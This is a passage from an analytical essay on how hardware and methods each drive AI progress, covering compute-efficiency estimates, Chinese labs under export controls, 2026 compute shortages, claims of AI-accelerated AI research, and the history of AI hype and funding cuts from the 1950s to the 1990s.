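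Sutton would expect more computing to keep favouring the same broad methods. Hooker worries that a better approach may be going unnoticed because it runs badly on graphics chips, and that designing chips ever more closely around today's networks makes this more likely. Her worry is reasonable but very hard to test, because nobody has developed the approaches that lost out.

### Dividing the credit

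Several researchers have tried to estimate how much hardware and methods each contribute to progress. In an early attempt, Katja Grace (2013) studied fields including chess, Go, physics simulation and logic problems. She concluded that gains from methods had been "roughly fifty to one hundred percent as large" as those from hardware (quoted in Hernandez and Brown, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, 2020). For chess and Go, she estimated how much a program's rating rises when hardware speed doubles, then credited software with all the improvement that faster hardware could not explain. Grace advised readers to treat her figures as optimistic, partly because people notice and measure the problems that are improving fast.

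Hernandez and Brown add a case where methods improved far more than hardware. On a collection of 1,892 practical planning problems, commercial software doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware. That compounds to a speedup of several hundred thousand times, while hardware improved about 1,500-fold. The head of one of the software companies designed the benchmark and analyzed the results, so he had a motive to show large gains. On the other hand, the tests stopped after 30,000 seconds, which made the oldest and slowest programs look faster than they were.

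Hernandez and Brown, both then at OpenAI, trained a series of published neural network designs until each matched AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. The best design of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It used half as many operations per pass through the images and needed 22 times fewer passes. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold improvement over the seven years between the two designs.

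The factor of 44 is less certain than it looks. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its makers had stopped there, the factor would have been 30. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the learning rate fell during training, and this alone often raised the measured efficiency of a design two- to fourfold.

Even if the figure is right, the share of progress due to better methods depends on the comparison. Set against the 11-fold improvement in chips, the roughly 25-fold improvement in methods accounts for about 60% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. But developers were also buying far more chips, and the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Combined with better methods, that growth produced a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute, of which methods account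 for only about 20% on the same scale. The 60% figure is more useful for comparing how fast engineers and programmers improved their products, while the 20% figure is better for explaining why the largest systems of 2018 could do so much more than AlexNet.

Training also gets cheaper for reasons other than better hardware and algorithms. In a contest to train an image network called ResNet-50 to a set accuracy as cheaply as possible, the cost fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. Hernandez and Brown had measured only a tenfold fall in the FLOP needed to reach that accuracy. Cheaper cloud services and software that kept the chips busier also helped lower the cost.

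The 22,000-fold estimate that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and others, mostly at Epoch AI. They collected results for over 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula in which a model's loss falls as its size and training text increase. The formula represents better methods by multiplying both quantities by a factor that grows with the calendar year. They found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Over 11 years, that interval implies a reduction of between about 700-fold and nearly 90-million-fold. They still concluded that growth in compute had improved performance more than better methods had.

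Gundlach and colleagues got a total several times lower, but still well inside that interval. Their more serious criticism is that the formula treats every gain as independent of scale. If they are right that the largest gains depend on scale, a single figure for "progress in methods" describes only the largest models, and part of the progress it measures would not exist without the compute that was available.

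A newer approach leaves the date and the compute out of the first step. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

score = *S*(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *α* is how sharply scores rise with capability, and *S* is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50%. Because models overlap in the tests they have taken, the fit puts all of them on one scale, even pairs that never took the same test. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models have gained about 0.55 a year.

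Measuring capability separately lets researchers compare the training compute used by equally capable models from different years. Ho and colleagues found efficiency gains higher than the earlier estimates, though broadly consistent with them. This makes it harder to argue that the 2024 figure was simply an exaggeration. However, the capability scale reduces each model to one number, which doesn't describe some models well. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one involving images. The scale also leaves out the compute used to run a model. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the scale. If only training compute is counted, its gain seems to come entirely from better methods, although those methods work by using more compute at inference.

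### Why the two are hard to separate

Statistics cannot easily divide the credit when compute and methods both improve every year. Suppose that capability rises by *a* points for every tenfold increase in training compute, and by another *b* points a year from better methods. Fivefold growth a year is 0.7 of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale, so

points gained per year = 0.7*a* + *b*

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, compute contributes 10.5 points a year and methods 3.5. If it adds 10, each contributes 7. Both splits fit the yearly record perfectly, as do many others. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 15 points per tenfold increase suggests the first split. But at that rate, the usual estimate that methods improve efficiency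 threefold a year implies about 7 points from methods, for a total of over 17, more than the index has gained.

A longer record doesn't help much if compute grows steadily throughout. Changes of pace are more useful, but several things tend to change at once. Non-reasoning models gained only 6 points a year on the index. The switch to reasoning was a new idea, but it also gave developers two new ways to use compute, in training by trial and error and in longer answers.

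The formula also treats *a* and *b* as independent causes. But if the pace claim is right, better methods depend on compute, and a better method makes it worth buying more compute. It would help to study a group of capable researchers who know the same methods as everyone else but have fewer chips.

### Chinese laboratories under export controls

The United States came close to creating such a group in October 2022, when it restricted sales of the best AI chips to China. The shortage did not begin at once. Nvidia made a version of its H100 for the Chinese market, the H800, which calculated almost as fast but exchanged data with other chips at less than half the speed. The US government banned the H800 a year later, but Chinese companies had stocked up by then.

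Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that, as of March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in their dataset and China had 15%. The dataset covered only a minority of the world's AI computing, and Chinese owners had reasons to hide their systems.

Chinese models usually trail the American frontier by less than a year. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that the gap had averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 months. When the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released V4 in spring 2026, it estimated that the model was three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. DeepSeek was judging its own product, and the real gap may have been wider because American laboratories had unreleased models, such as Anthropic's Mythos.

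These figures are roughly what one would expect from the compute gap alone. At 15 index points per tenfold increase, having a fifth of the compute should lower the score by about 10 points, or nine months of progress at the recent pace. The match is probably partly a coincidence, because national totals are a poor guide to how much compute went into any one model, and Chinese researchers may have had better or worse methods than the Americans.

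DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, shows how much good methods could do with limited hardware. By its developers' account, the final training run used 2,048 H800s for about two months. The model activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta had used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, over 11 times as much, to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, and V3 beat that model on most of DeepSeek's tests. Meta had deliberately chosen a simpler design that uses every parameter for each token, so V3's advantage over the most efficient American models was smaller than its advantage over Llama. The H800's slow connections shaped V3's design, much as Hooker would expect. DeepSeek's engineers limited how many machines each token could be sent to and wrote their own communication code so that data transfers happened during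 calculation.

Chinese developers have mostly blamed a lack of advanced chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In the same interview he said that the best Chinese work was also behind in methods. He estimated that weaker model designs and training doubled the compute needed for a given result, and that less efficient use of data doubled it again. V3 suggests that DeepSeek closed much of this gap within months.

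According to the December 2025 technical report for DeepSeek-V3.2, the model had less world knowledge than its leading rivals because its training had used less compute. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a reason closer to Goertzel's claim about pace. He said that OpenAI could devote a great deal of compute to research on the next generation, while serving customers used up most of Alibaba's. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. All these developers would benefit from looser export controls, but Lin's forecast was unfavorable to his own employer.

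The greatest weakness of this natural experiment is that Chinese laboratories can learn from American ones. They read the same papers and can train their models on the answers of stronger ones, a technique called distillation. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek has said that it didn't deliberately train V3's base model on OpenAI's output, but web pages in its training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models. Some Chinese companies have also rented restricted chips abroad or obtained smuggled ones, so the shortage was milder than one would expect from the rules.

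The trend in the capability gap is some evidence that such borrowing, or better methods, made up for missing compute. Epoch AI found that training compute for the top Chinese language models had grown about threefold a year since late 2021, compared with fivefold elsewhere. If nothing else had changed, the gap should have widened by about three months every year, but it has not clearly widened.

Following is also easier than leading, because a laboratory six months behind can skip many failed experiments. It knows that the next step is possible and often knows roughly how its rivals took it. The Chinese record shows that skilled researchers can catch up most of the way despite a compute shortage. It is much weaker evidence of how quickly they would have advanced with nobody ahead of them, as was the case for the whole field before 2012.

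### The shortages of 2026

American companies have had far more chips than Chinese companies but have still complained of shortages. Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, said at a Cisco conference early in 2026 that his teams and the model developers "wind up being the limiting factor" on what the company could deliver. According to Fintool, a financial information service, he added that every gain in efficiency "gets consumed instantaneously". The Decoder reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, later raised its planned investment for 2026 from $180 to $190 billion to $195 to $205 billion and said that demand was still growing faster than investment.

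Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, told CNBC in February 2026 that a shortage of memory chips was holding back research as well as products, because researchers need many chips to test an idea at a scale where they can tell whether it works. By his account, hardware was limiting the pace of research even for a lab with one of the largest computing budgets in the world. Microsoft was short of electricity. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that he had chips he could not plug in because the company could not build sites with power fast enough.

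OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that more compute in earlier years would have brought customers and revenue faster. Much of the shortage she and Vahdat described concerned running models for customers, but it also affects research, which uses the same chips. SemiAnalysis, which studies the chip industry, wrote that the Gemini team and Google's cloud business used to "desperately fight" over compute and that the cloud business had won. The firm gave DeepMind no chance of returning to the frontier, partly because of poor allocation of compute.

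Such complaints deserve some skepticism. Executives asking investors for hundreds of billions of dollars have good reason to say demand is unlimited, and a laboratory can always think of experiments to run on more chips. The supply figures are better evidence that the limit is real. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Training compute for leading models has grown fivefold a year. If both rates continued and a leading training run now needed 2% of the new supply, one five years later would need 64%.

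Leading laboratories have been able to increase their computing power faster than the total supply has grown because others still own most AI compute. Epoch AI expects they could take a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend on how fast the industry makes chips. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up chip production enough to maintain the trend would require dramatic economic changes.

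### What made the models of 2026 better

Google DeepMind returned to the frontier. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the new model 53 points on an index of intelligence tests, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above the last large Gemini model. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said in the summer that Gemini's next leap depended on much larger base models.

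In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research and development. Argon had scored above the trend on DeepMind's internal index, and the news site Decrypt, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), reports that the company credited the score to more compute and organisational investment.

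This statement comes from people who can see the compute figures, but it concerns one model, and "organisational investment" could include a great deal of work on methods. Argon also wrote an average of 62,000 tokens per task in the outside tests, compared with 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra, so some of its score may come from extra computing while it answers, though some models use more computing per token than others.

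About seven weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had replaced Hassabis as head of DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the term as AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. The two statements can both be true, since AI may do much of the work needed to maintain the usual pace of progress without increasing it. They also served different purposes. A safety report that found an acceleration would have invited demands for tighter precautions, while an interview about rapid releases is a natural place to praise the company's tools.

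The evidence of an acceleration is stronger at Anthropic. METR had unusual access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's work on AI research probably caused most of the increase.

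Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" that depends on this distinction. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that the cause must plausibly be AI doing the research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. But Anthropic has also been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, and it removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore cannot check how much of the doubling came from extra chips.

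## Case histories of promises, disappointment and funding cuts

The argument about reputation rests on a handful of episodes between 1954 and the early 1990s. In each, people promised more from AI than they delivered, and governments or customers later withdrew money. This sequence fits the argument, but funders also had other reasons to cut spending, and the work that suffered was not always on general intelligence.

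### Machine translation

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer that translated Russian into English. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that in three to five years computer translation in important fields "may well be an accomplished fact". The program had a vocabulary of 250 words, and its makers had chosen the 49 sentences it translated. The US government was eager to read Soviet science and spent about $20 million on machine translation over the following decade or so.

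In 1964, at the request of the head of the National Science Foundation, the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to review machine translation research. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defined machine translation as producing a useful translation with no human translating or editing. By that definition, no computer had yet translated ordinary scientific writing, and the committee did not expect one to do so soon. The committee found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and saw no shortage of human translators. According to *ALPAC report*, a page by Pangeanic, which sells machine translation, the committee calculated that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers.

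Government support then largely ended, though not immediately. Pangeanic mentions projects that continued, including one at Wayne State University. The decline may have started before the report. Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that only a few American institutions had machine translation projects and that "the bloom is now off the rose", and he expected the committee's findings to make matters worse.

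Translation is a narrow task, and ALPAC did not want to stop basic research. In its National Academies report, the committee called excellent research in linguistics essential and said that it must use computers. But Hutchins (1996), a historian of machine translation, points out that most of the funded research on language processing at the time was full-scale machine translation, so cutting translation meant cutting most of that research.

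The committee argued mainly from cost and quality, and its argument would have counted against the machines even if Dostert had promised nothing. Without his promise, though, the machines might have had much less funding to cut.

People at the time mostly blamed missing knowledge rather than slow computers. In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the first full-time researcher in the field, gave the example "The box was in the pen". A reader knows that boxes don't fit inside writing pens, so this pen must be a child's playpen. Bar-Hillel argued that a program would need an encyclopedia's worth of such facts, and he thought the idea of supplying them was absurd. Locke (1975) made a similar point in *Machine Translation* nine years after ALPAC, arguing that infants first work out what a speaker means and use that as a clue to the language, whereas computers "cannot predict meaning".

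Still, the method that eventually worked would have been hopeless on the computers of the 1960s. The transformer was introduced in 2017 as a translation system, and "Attention Is All You Need" estimates that training the smaller version took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP. A computer doing a million operations a second would have needed about 100,000 years. The transformer also learned from millions of translated sentences. Nobody has found a program that could have translated well on a 1966 computer, though one might exist.

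### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, designed the perceptron, a simple artificial neural network. It multiplies each input *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold *θ*:

answer yes if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ > *θ*, otherwise no

Rosenblatt's perceptron adjusts its weights after each mistake. He correctly claimed that if some set of weights gets every example right, this procedure will find one in a finite number of steps.

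In July 1958 Rosenblatt and the Office of Naval Research, which paid for the project, presented the perceptron to the press in Washington. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a computer able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt demonstrated only a simulation on a $2 million IBM computer, which learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of a field and was correct 97 times out of 100. Olazaran (1991) explains in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* that the perceptron judged pictures by how much they overlapped, so it could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size placed at random.

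Rosenblatt complained that the newspapers had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but he was partly to blame for the overclaiming, since he wrote in 1959 that his machine was "capable of having original ideas". The Navy, which funded him, also contributed because it wanted the publicity. Marshall Yovits, who managed the project's funding at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that a government organisation needs press releases to keep its public support.

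Marvin Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert set out to prove what perceptrons could not do. For example, no perceptron with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, can answer yes when exactly one input is 1 and no otherwise. Such a perceptron adds up the weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, of the inputs that are 1, and answers yes if the total is above a threshold *θ*. It must answer yes when either input alone is 1, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each be above *θ*. It must answer no when both inputs are 0, which makes the total 0, so *θ* cannot be negative. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ is more than 2*θ*, which is at least *θ*, and the perceptron wrongly answers yes when both inputs are 1. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert proved more general results of this kind, including one about deciding whether all the parts of a figure are connected.

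Neural-network funding "soon dwindled to almost nothing" after the book, according to a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, quoted in Muehlhauser's (2016) review of past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy. Olazaran does not dispute the decline, but he disputes the usual explanation that Rosenblatt exaggerated and the book exposed him. He found that Rosenblatt and other neural-network researchers often acknowledged the limits of their machines, and that the field was already in crisis by the mid-1960s. One of the main groups, at Stanford Research Institute, abandoned neural networks for robotics. Another, led by Bernard Widrow, successfully applied its techniques to filters and antennas instead.

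Competition for money was also important. Papert later admitted to "some hostility" behind the book and wrote that he and Minsky had thought funding was being wasted on neural networks. Minsky told Olazaran that the neural-network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines". He and Papert favoured symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. For ten years from 1964, the US defence research agency ARPA provided about three quarters of American AI funding and concentrated it on a few centres for symbolic AI. Olazaran later argued that the official history of the dispute grew out of the symbolic researchers' need to establish their approach as the legitimate one.

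This case therefore fits the argument about AGI poorly. Both sides wanted general intelligence, and much of their dispute was about which route to it deserved funding.

Faster computers could not have overcome the limits of the single-layer perceptron, because those limits are mathematical. A network with an extra layer can solve the two-input problem, but Rosenblatt, Widrow's group and the Stanford Research Institute group all struggled to train such networks. They lacked the idea of backpropagation, although they were short of computers too. The Stanford group did not get a computer for simulations until 1964, very late in its project. ARPA's favoured laboratories had privileged access to large machines, so the shortage was partly the result of a funding decision.

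### The forecasts of Simon and Minsky

In a 1957 talk Herbert Simon said there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics found valuable. In 1960 he forecast that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do, and he published this forecast in a 1965 book. Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm".

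Muehlhauser tracked down many of these forecasts and read them in context. Simon's twenty-year prediction was less sweeping than it sounds. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in rough physical work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services. He was partly making an economic point about which jobs it would pay to automate, though he still said machines would be technically capable of every job.

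The most extreme quotation may have been made up. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. The journalist, Brad Darrach, also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and greatly exaggerated the abilities of Shakey, a robot at Stanford Research Institute that could barely get along straight corridors. But Charles Rosen, who had worked on the robot, told Olazaran that the article was good in some ways because "we got a lot of notoriety from it". Olazaran thinks the article helped the group get funding.

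Most early publications on AI included no forecast. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. Muehlhauser concludes that hype about general AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after that, and that people now commonly exaggerate the hype. He calls these impressions and says he only skimmed some of the histories. His review shows that the overclaims came from a prominent minority. That may have been enough to damage the whole field, since funders are more likely to remember a famous scientist's prediction than to notice that a colleague made none.

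Each of these forecasts is hard to connect to a particular cut. ARPA was most generous from 1961 to 1966, within a decade of Simon's talk. If the forecasts affected funding in those years, they probably increased it.

### The Lighthill report

The strongest evidence that disappointment hurt general AI in particular comes from Britain. In 1971 Brian Flowers, head of the Science Research Council, asked James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician at Cambridge with no background in AI, to review the field. Lighthill spent about two months on it. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) divided AI into advanced automation, computer models of the brain and nervous system, and a "bridge" between them, which Lighthill called building robots. The bridge included general problem-solving, understanding language and coordinating hand and eye.

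Lighthill found respectable, though disappointing, progress in automation and brain modelling, but almost none in the bridge work between them. He wrote that a general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever" and that the failure of "inflated predictions" had embarrassed researchers. Some respected researchers were still making such predictions in 1972, when they suggested in letters to him that an all-purpose intelligence might arrive in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill expected the bridge work to lose its prestige and then its funding after further failures.

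Lighthill blamed the failures mainly on the combinatorial explosion in the number of possibilities to search. In theorem proving, he wrote, the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". He also blamed the pursuit of generality, since programs worked only when people had built in a great deal of knowledge about one kind of problem, as with DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements.

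Lighthill's own evidence is less one-sided. He listed limited computer power among the reasons robots worked only in tiny artificial worlds, such as a table of coloured blocks. He called the large amount of computer time needed to tell everyday objects apart "most discouraging". He greatly admired Terry Winograd's program, which discussed the blocks in English, but wrote that it needed a large computer to hold even a slow conversation. Lighthill assumed that extending such programs would run into the combinatorial explosion. That was reasonable for the methods of the time, but networks that learn from examples do not search through every combination. He thought machine recognition of handwriting "completely out of reach", but LeCun's network was reading handwritten digits 16 years later.

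Researchers objected to the report at once. McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, noted that Lighthill said he had no previous acquaintance with the field and referred to many authors but no specific papers. McCarthy also said AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, complained in a reply printed with the report that Lighthill had read the work of the leading American researchers but had not asked for their views.

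Some of the pressure for cuts came from British science policy. Edinburgh wanted to buy an American PDP-10 computer. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) says the research council was worried about costs and gave Lighthill "quite a strong steer" about what it expected him to find. Its source is the historian Jon Agar, who worked from Lighthill's and Michie's papers. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) also argues that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. If so, he might have rejected general AI even if nobody had exaggerated its prospects.

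Agar also quotes the sociologist James Fleck, who wrote that the Edinburgh group's publicity and light teaching duties had made other departments at the university hostile. In 1982 Lighthill wrote that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh by letting the university reorganise the work "while Michie moved to the sidelines". Lighthill had reason to defend his own report, and in the same year two other reviewers recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that the group had not flourished as much as he said.

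Michie requested the PDP-10 more for its software than for its speed. American laboratories had written their AI software for it, and he said British computers had no suitable software of their own. The funding cut therefore made it harder for British researchers to build on American programs.

Lighthill did not recommend cutting a specific sum, and histories usually measure the damage by how many universities were affected. One history that Muehlhauser quotes says the government ended support at all but two universities, while other accounts say research continued at Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex. The government did not start a large programme until 1983, when it set up the £350 million Alvey programme for computing in response to Japan.

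Lighthill also reported a consensus that nobody would build highly general learning systems in the twentieth century. Nobody did, even in the United States, where Michie estimated that the effort was at least twenty times the size of the British one. This makes it harder to claim that Lighthill's report greatly delayed AGI.

### The American cuts of the 1970s

ARPA, which became DARPA in 1972, had given the leading AI laboratories millions of dollars with few conditions. Moravec later blamed his colleagues for the end of this arrangement, telling the historian Daniel Crevier that they had been caught in "a web of increasing exaggeration". He said they had promised DARPA too much, fallen short, and felt unable to promise less in the next proposal. He also said that people at DARPA had talked of teaching some researchers a lesson by cutting contracts worth $2 million a year "to almost nothing".

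Speech recognition is the best-known example. In 1971 DARPA began a five-year programme to build systems to understand connected speech from a limited vocabulary. By Crevier's account, DARPA believed that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had promised a system that would take spoken commands from a pilot. They delivered one that recognised speech only if the words came in a particular order, and in 1974 DARPA cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year. The 1974 cancellation is hard to reconcile with the programme's schedule, because Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems at its planned end in 1976. One of them, Harpy, came closer than any other entry to meeting the original goals.

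Slow hardware also limited Harpy. It handled a vocabulary of about 1,000 words but needed some 28 million instructions for each second of speech. A typical research computer of the time, running about a million instructions a second, would have taken nearly half a minute to process it, far too slow for a pilot. A faster computer would have removed the delay but not the restriction on word order. Later researchers built successful commercial systems using much faster machines and statistical methods that the Carnegie Mellon team had helped to develop.

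The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 is a rival explanation for the cuts. It required the US Defense Department to fund research with a direct military purpose instead of undirected basic research. According to Olazaran, ARPA's funding had already stopped growing in the late 1960s, during the Vietnam War, and the agency had begun to examine the military value of its research more closely. These changes came before the speech programme began, so disappointment with it cannot have caused them.

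The amendment also explains better than Moravec's story why general research lost out to applications. DARPA continued to pay for projects with clear military goals, such as autonomous tanks and systems for managing battles, while open-ended research lost funding. If DARPA had merely lost faith in AI, it would have cut AI of every kind. The two explanations are compatible, since disappointment may have determined which laboratories suffered most when the rules changed.

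Some historians doubt that there was a general winter. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, calls roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" and says that the promise of applications kept overall funding up. The historian Thomas Haigh found that membership of SIGART, the main American society for AI researchers, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. That is about 23% a year, slightly faster than in the previous four years. Joining a society costs little, so membership doesn't measure how well laboratories were funded. But its growth is strong evidence against the claim that the cuts drove people out of AI as a whole. General AI research could still have lost people if the newcomers were working on applications.

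### Expert systems and the second boom

By the early 1980s AI had a commercial product, the expert system, which applies rules collected from human specialists to one kind of problem. Digital Equipment Corporation used one called R1 to configure computer orders and estimated by 1986 that R1 was saving the company $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

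Muehlhauser concludes that the hype of this period was mainly about useful narrow systems. A collection of published forecasts of human-level AI includes only three from between 1971 and 1992, all based on the growth of computing power. If he is right, most of the overclaims before the second downturn were not about AGI. AGI research could still have suffered, because investors and officials used the same label for it and for narrow systems.

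The term "AI winter" dates from the height of this boom. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, a panel of researchers described how excessive expectations could set off a chain reaction, like a nuclear winter, in which pessimism would spread from researchers to the press and then to funders, until serious research ended. Drew McDermott, the moderator, asked his colleagues to prevent an "AI Winter" by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

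Patrick Winston, who ran the AI laboratory at MIT, had given a similar warning in *Fortune* in 1982. He recalled that when money for AI was hard to get, researchers had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Here the shortage of money caused the overclaims, which reverses part of the usual account. Moravec's story about DARPA proposals has the same pattern. Once a field is short of money, the shortage and the exaggeration can each make the other worse, and it becomes difficult to tell which came first.

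In 1987 the market for Lisp machines collapsed. These were expensive computers specialised for Lisp, the programming language most American AI researchers used. Workstations from Sun and other companies had become fast enough to run the same programs, and cheaper desktop computers soon were too. An industry worth half a billion dollars disappeared within about a year. These companies failed because competing hardware improved, and their customers could keep using AI software on cheaper machines, so the collapse is poor evidence of disappointment with AI, though it must have looked bad to investors.

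Expert systems also disappointed their users. They were expensive to update, could not learn, and sometimes made absurd mistakes in unusual cases. Minsky and Roger Schank, another AI researcher, had argued in 1984 that these systems used twenty-year-old techniques that had "merely become practical as computer power got cheaper". In their view, faster computers had made the boom possible, and a lack of new ideas limited how far it could go.

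James Hendler, an AI researcher who later worked at DARPA, attributed the end of the boom to several of these causes, not hype alone, in *Avoiding Another AI Winter* (2008). In his view, the cuts to basic research in the 1970s meant that by the late 1980s companies had used up the earlier research and few new ideas were ready to make expert systems less brittle, just as workstations were undercutting the Lisp machines. This is plausible, and it would mean that a funding cut can do most of its damage a decade later. But the growth in SIGART's membership and Nilsson's description of the years after 1975 count against a general shortage of research, so Hendler's account holds only if the shortage was specifically in basic research.

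### Japan's Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

Governments also invested in AI during the boom. In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set aside $850 million for the Fifth Generation project, whose aims included machines that could hold conversations, translate languages, interpret pictures and reason like people. By 1991 the project had not met these aims, and it ended in 1992.

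The Japanese engineers designed and built special computers with many processors to carry out logical deductions in parallel, but ordinary processors improved quickly and few people outside the project wanted the special machines. The project had faster hardware for its chosen method and still could not build a system that conversed or translated well. This favours Pennachin and Goertzel's explanation that the project lacked a theory of mind over the claim that it lacked computing power for its chosen methods. It doesn't show what other methods could have done with more compute.

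The United States responded with the Strategic Computing programme in 1983. In its plan, DARPA declared that the country stood "at the threshold of a new generation of computing technology". It promised an autonomous land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing battles. By 1985 the agency had spent $100 million on 92 projects at 60 institutions. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, in their history *Strategic Computing*, put the total over ten years at about $1 billion.

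The planners said openly that existing computers were too slow. They estimated that the land vehicle's vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, between 200 and more than 3,000 times the 30 to 50 million that the most powerful conventional computers managed. DARPA therefore included new parallel computers in the same programme. The promised vehicle depended on this promised hardware, and a delay to either would have made both look like failures.

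In 1987 Jack Schwartz took over the DARPA office in charge of computing. He dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut AI funding severely. He thought the agency should back the most promising technologies and did not expect AI to be the next one. People inside the programme also blamed poor communication and organisation. The vehicle and the pilot's assistant survived the cuts, but neither reached the armed forces. DART, a planning tool from the battle-management work, was a success and reportedly saved enough money during the Gulf War of 1990–91 to repay everything DARPA had ever invested in AI.

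Schwartz's cuts are fairly good evidence that disappointment mattered, since he said he made them because he had a low opinion of AI itself. But the work he attacked was largely narrow, and a new manager with different tastes might have cut it anyway. Roland and Shiman write that the programme later shifted its emphasis towards high-performance computing. If the pace of AI depended mainly on hardware, some of the money that AI research lost may have helped later AI research.

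### Did slow computers break the promises?

Simon's chess forecast is a useful test because researchers can now use modern software to estimate how much computing power the task requires. In Hippke's experiment, a 2016 chess program needed 68 million instructions a second to play at Kasparov's level. A typical laboratory computer in 1967, when Simon's ten years ran out, did about one million at best. The real gap was smaller, because the champion of 1967 was weaker than Kasparov by modern ratings and the fastest supercomputers outran laboratory machines. Even so, the computers of 1967 were probably too slow for Simon's forecast to come true, even with half a century of improvements in chess software.

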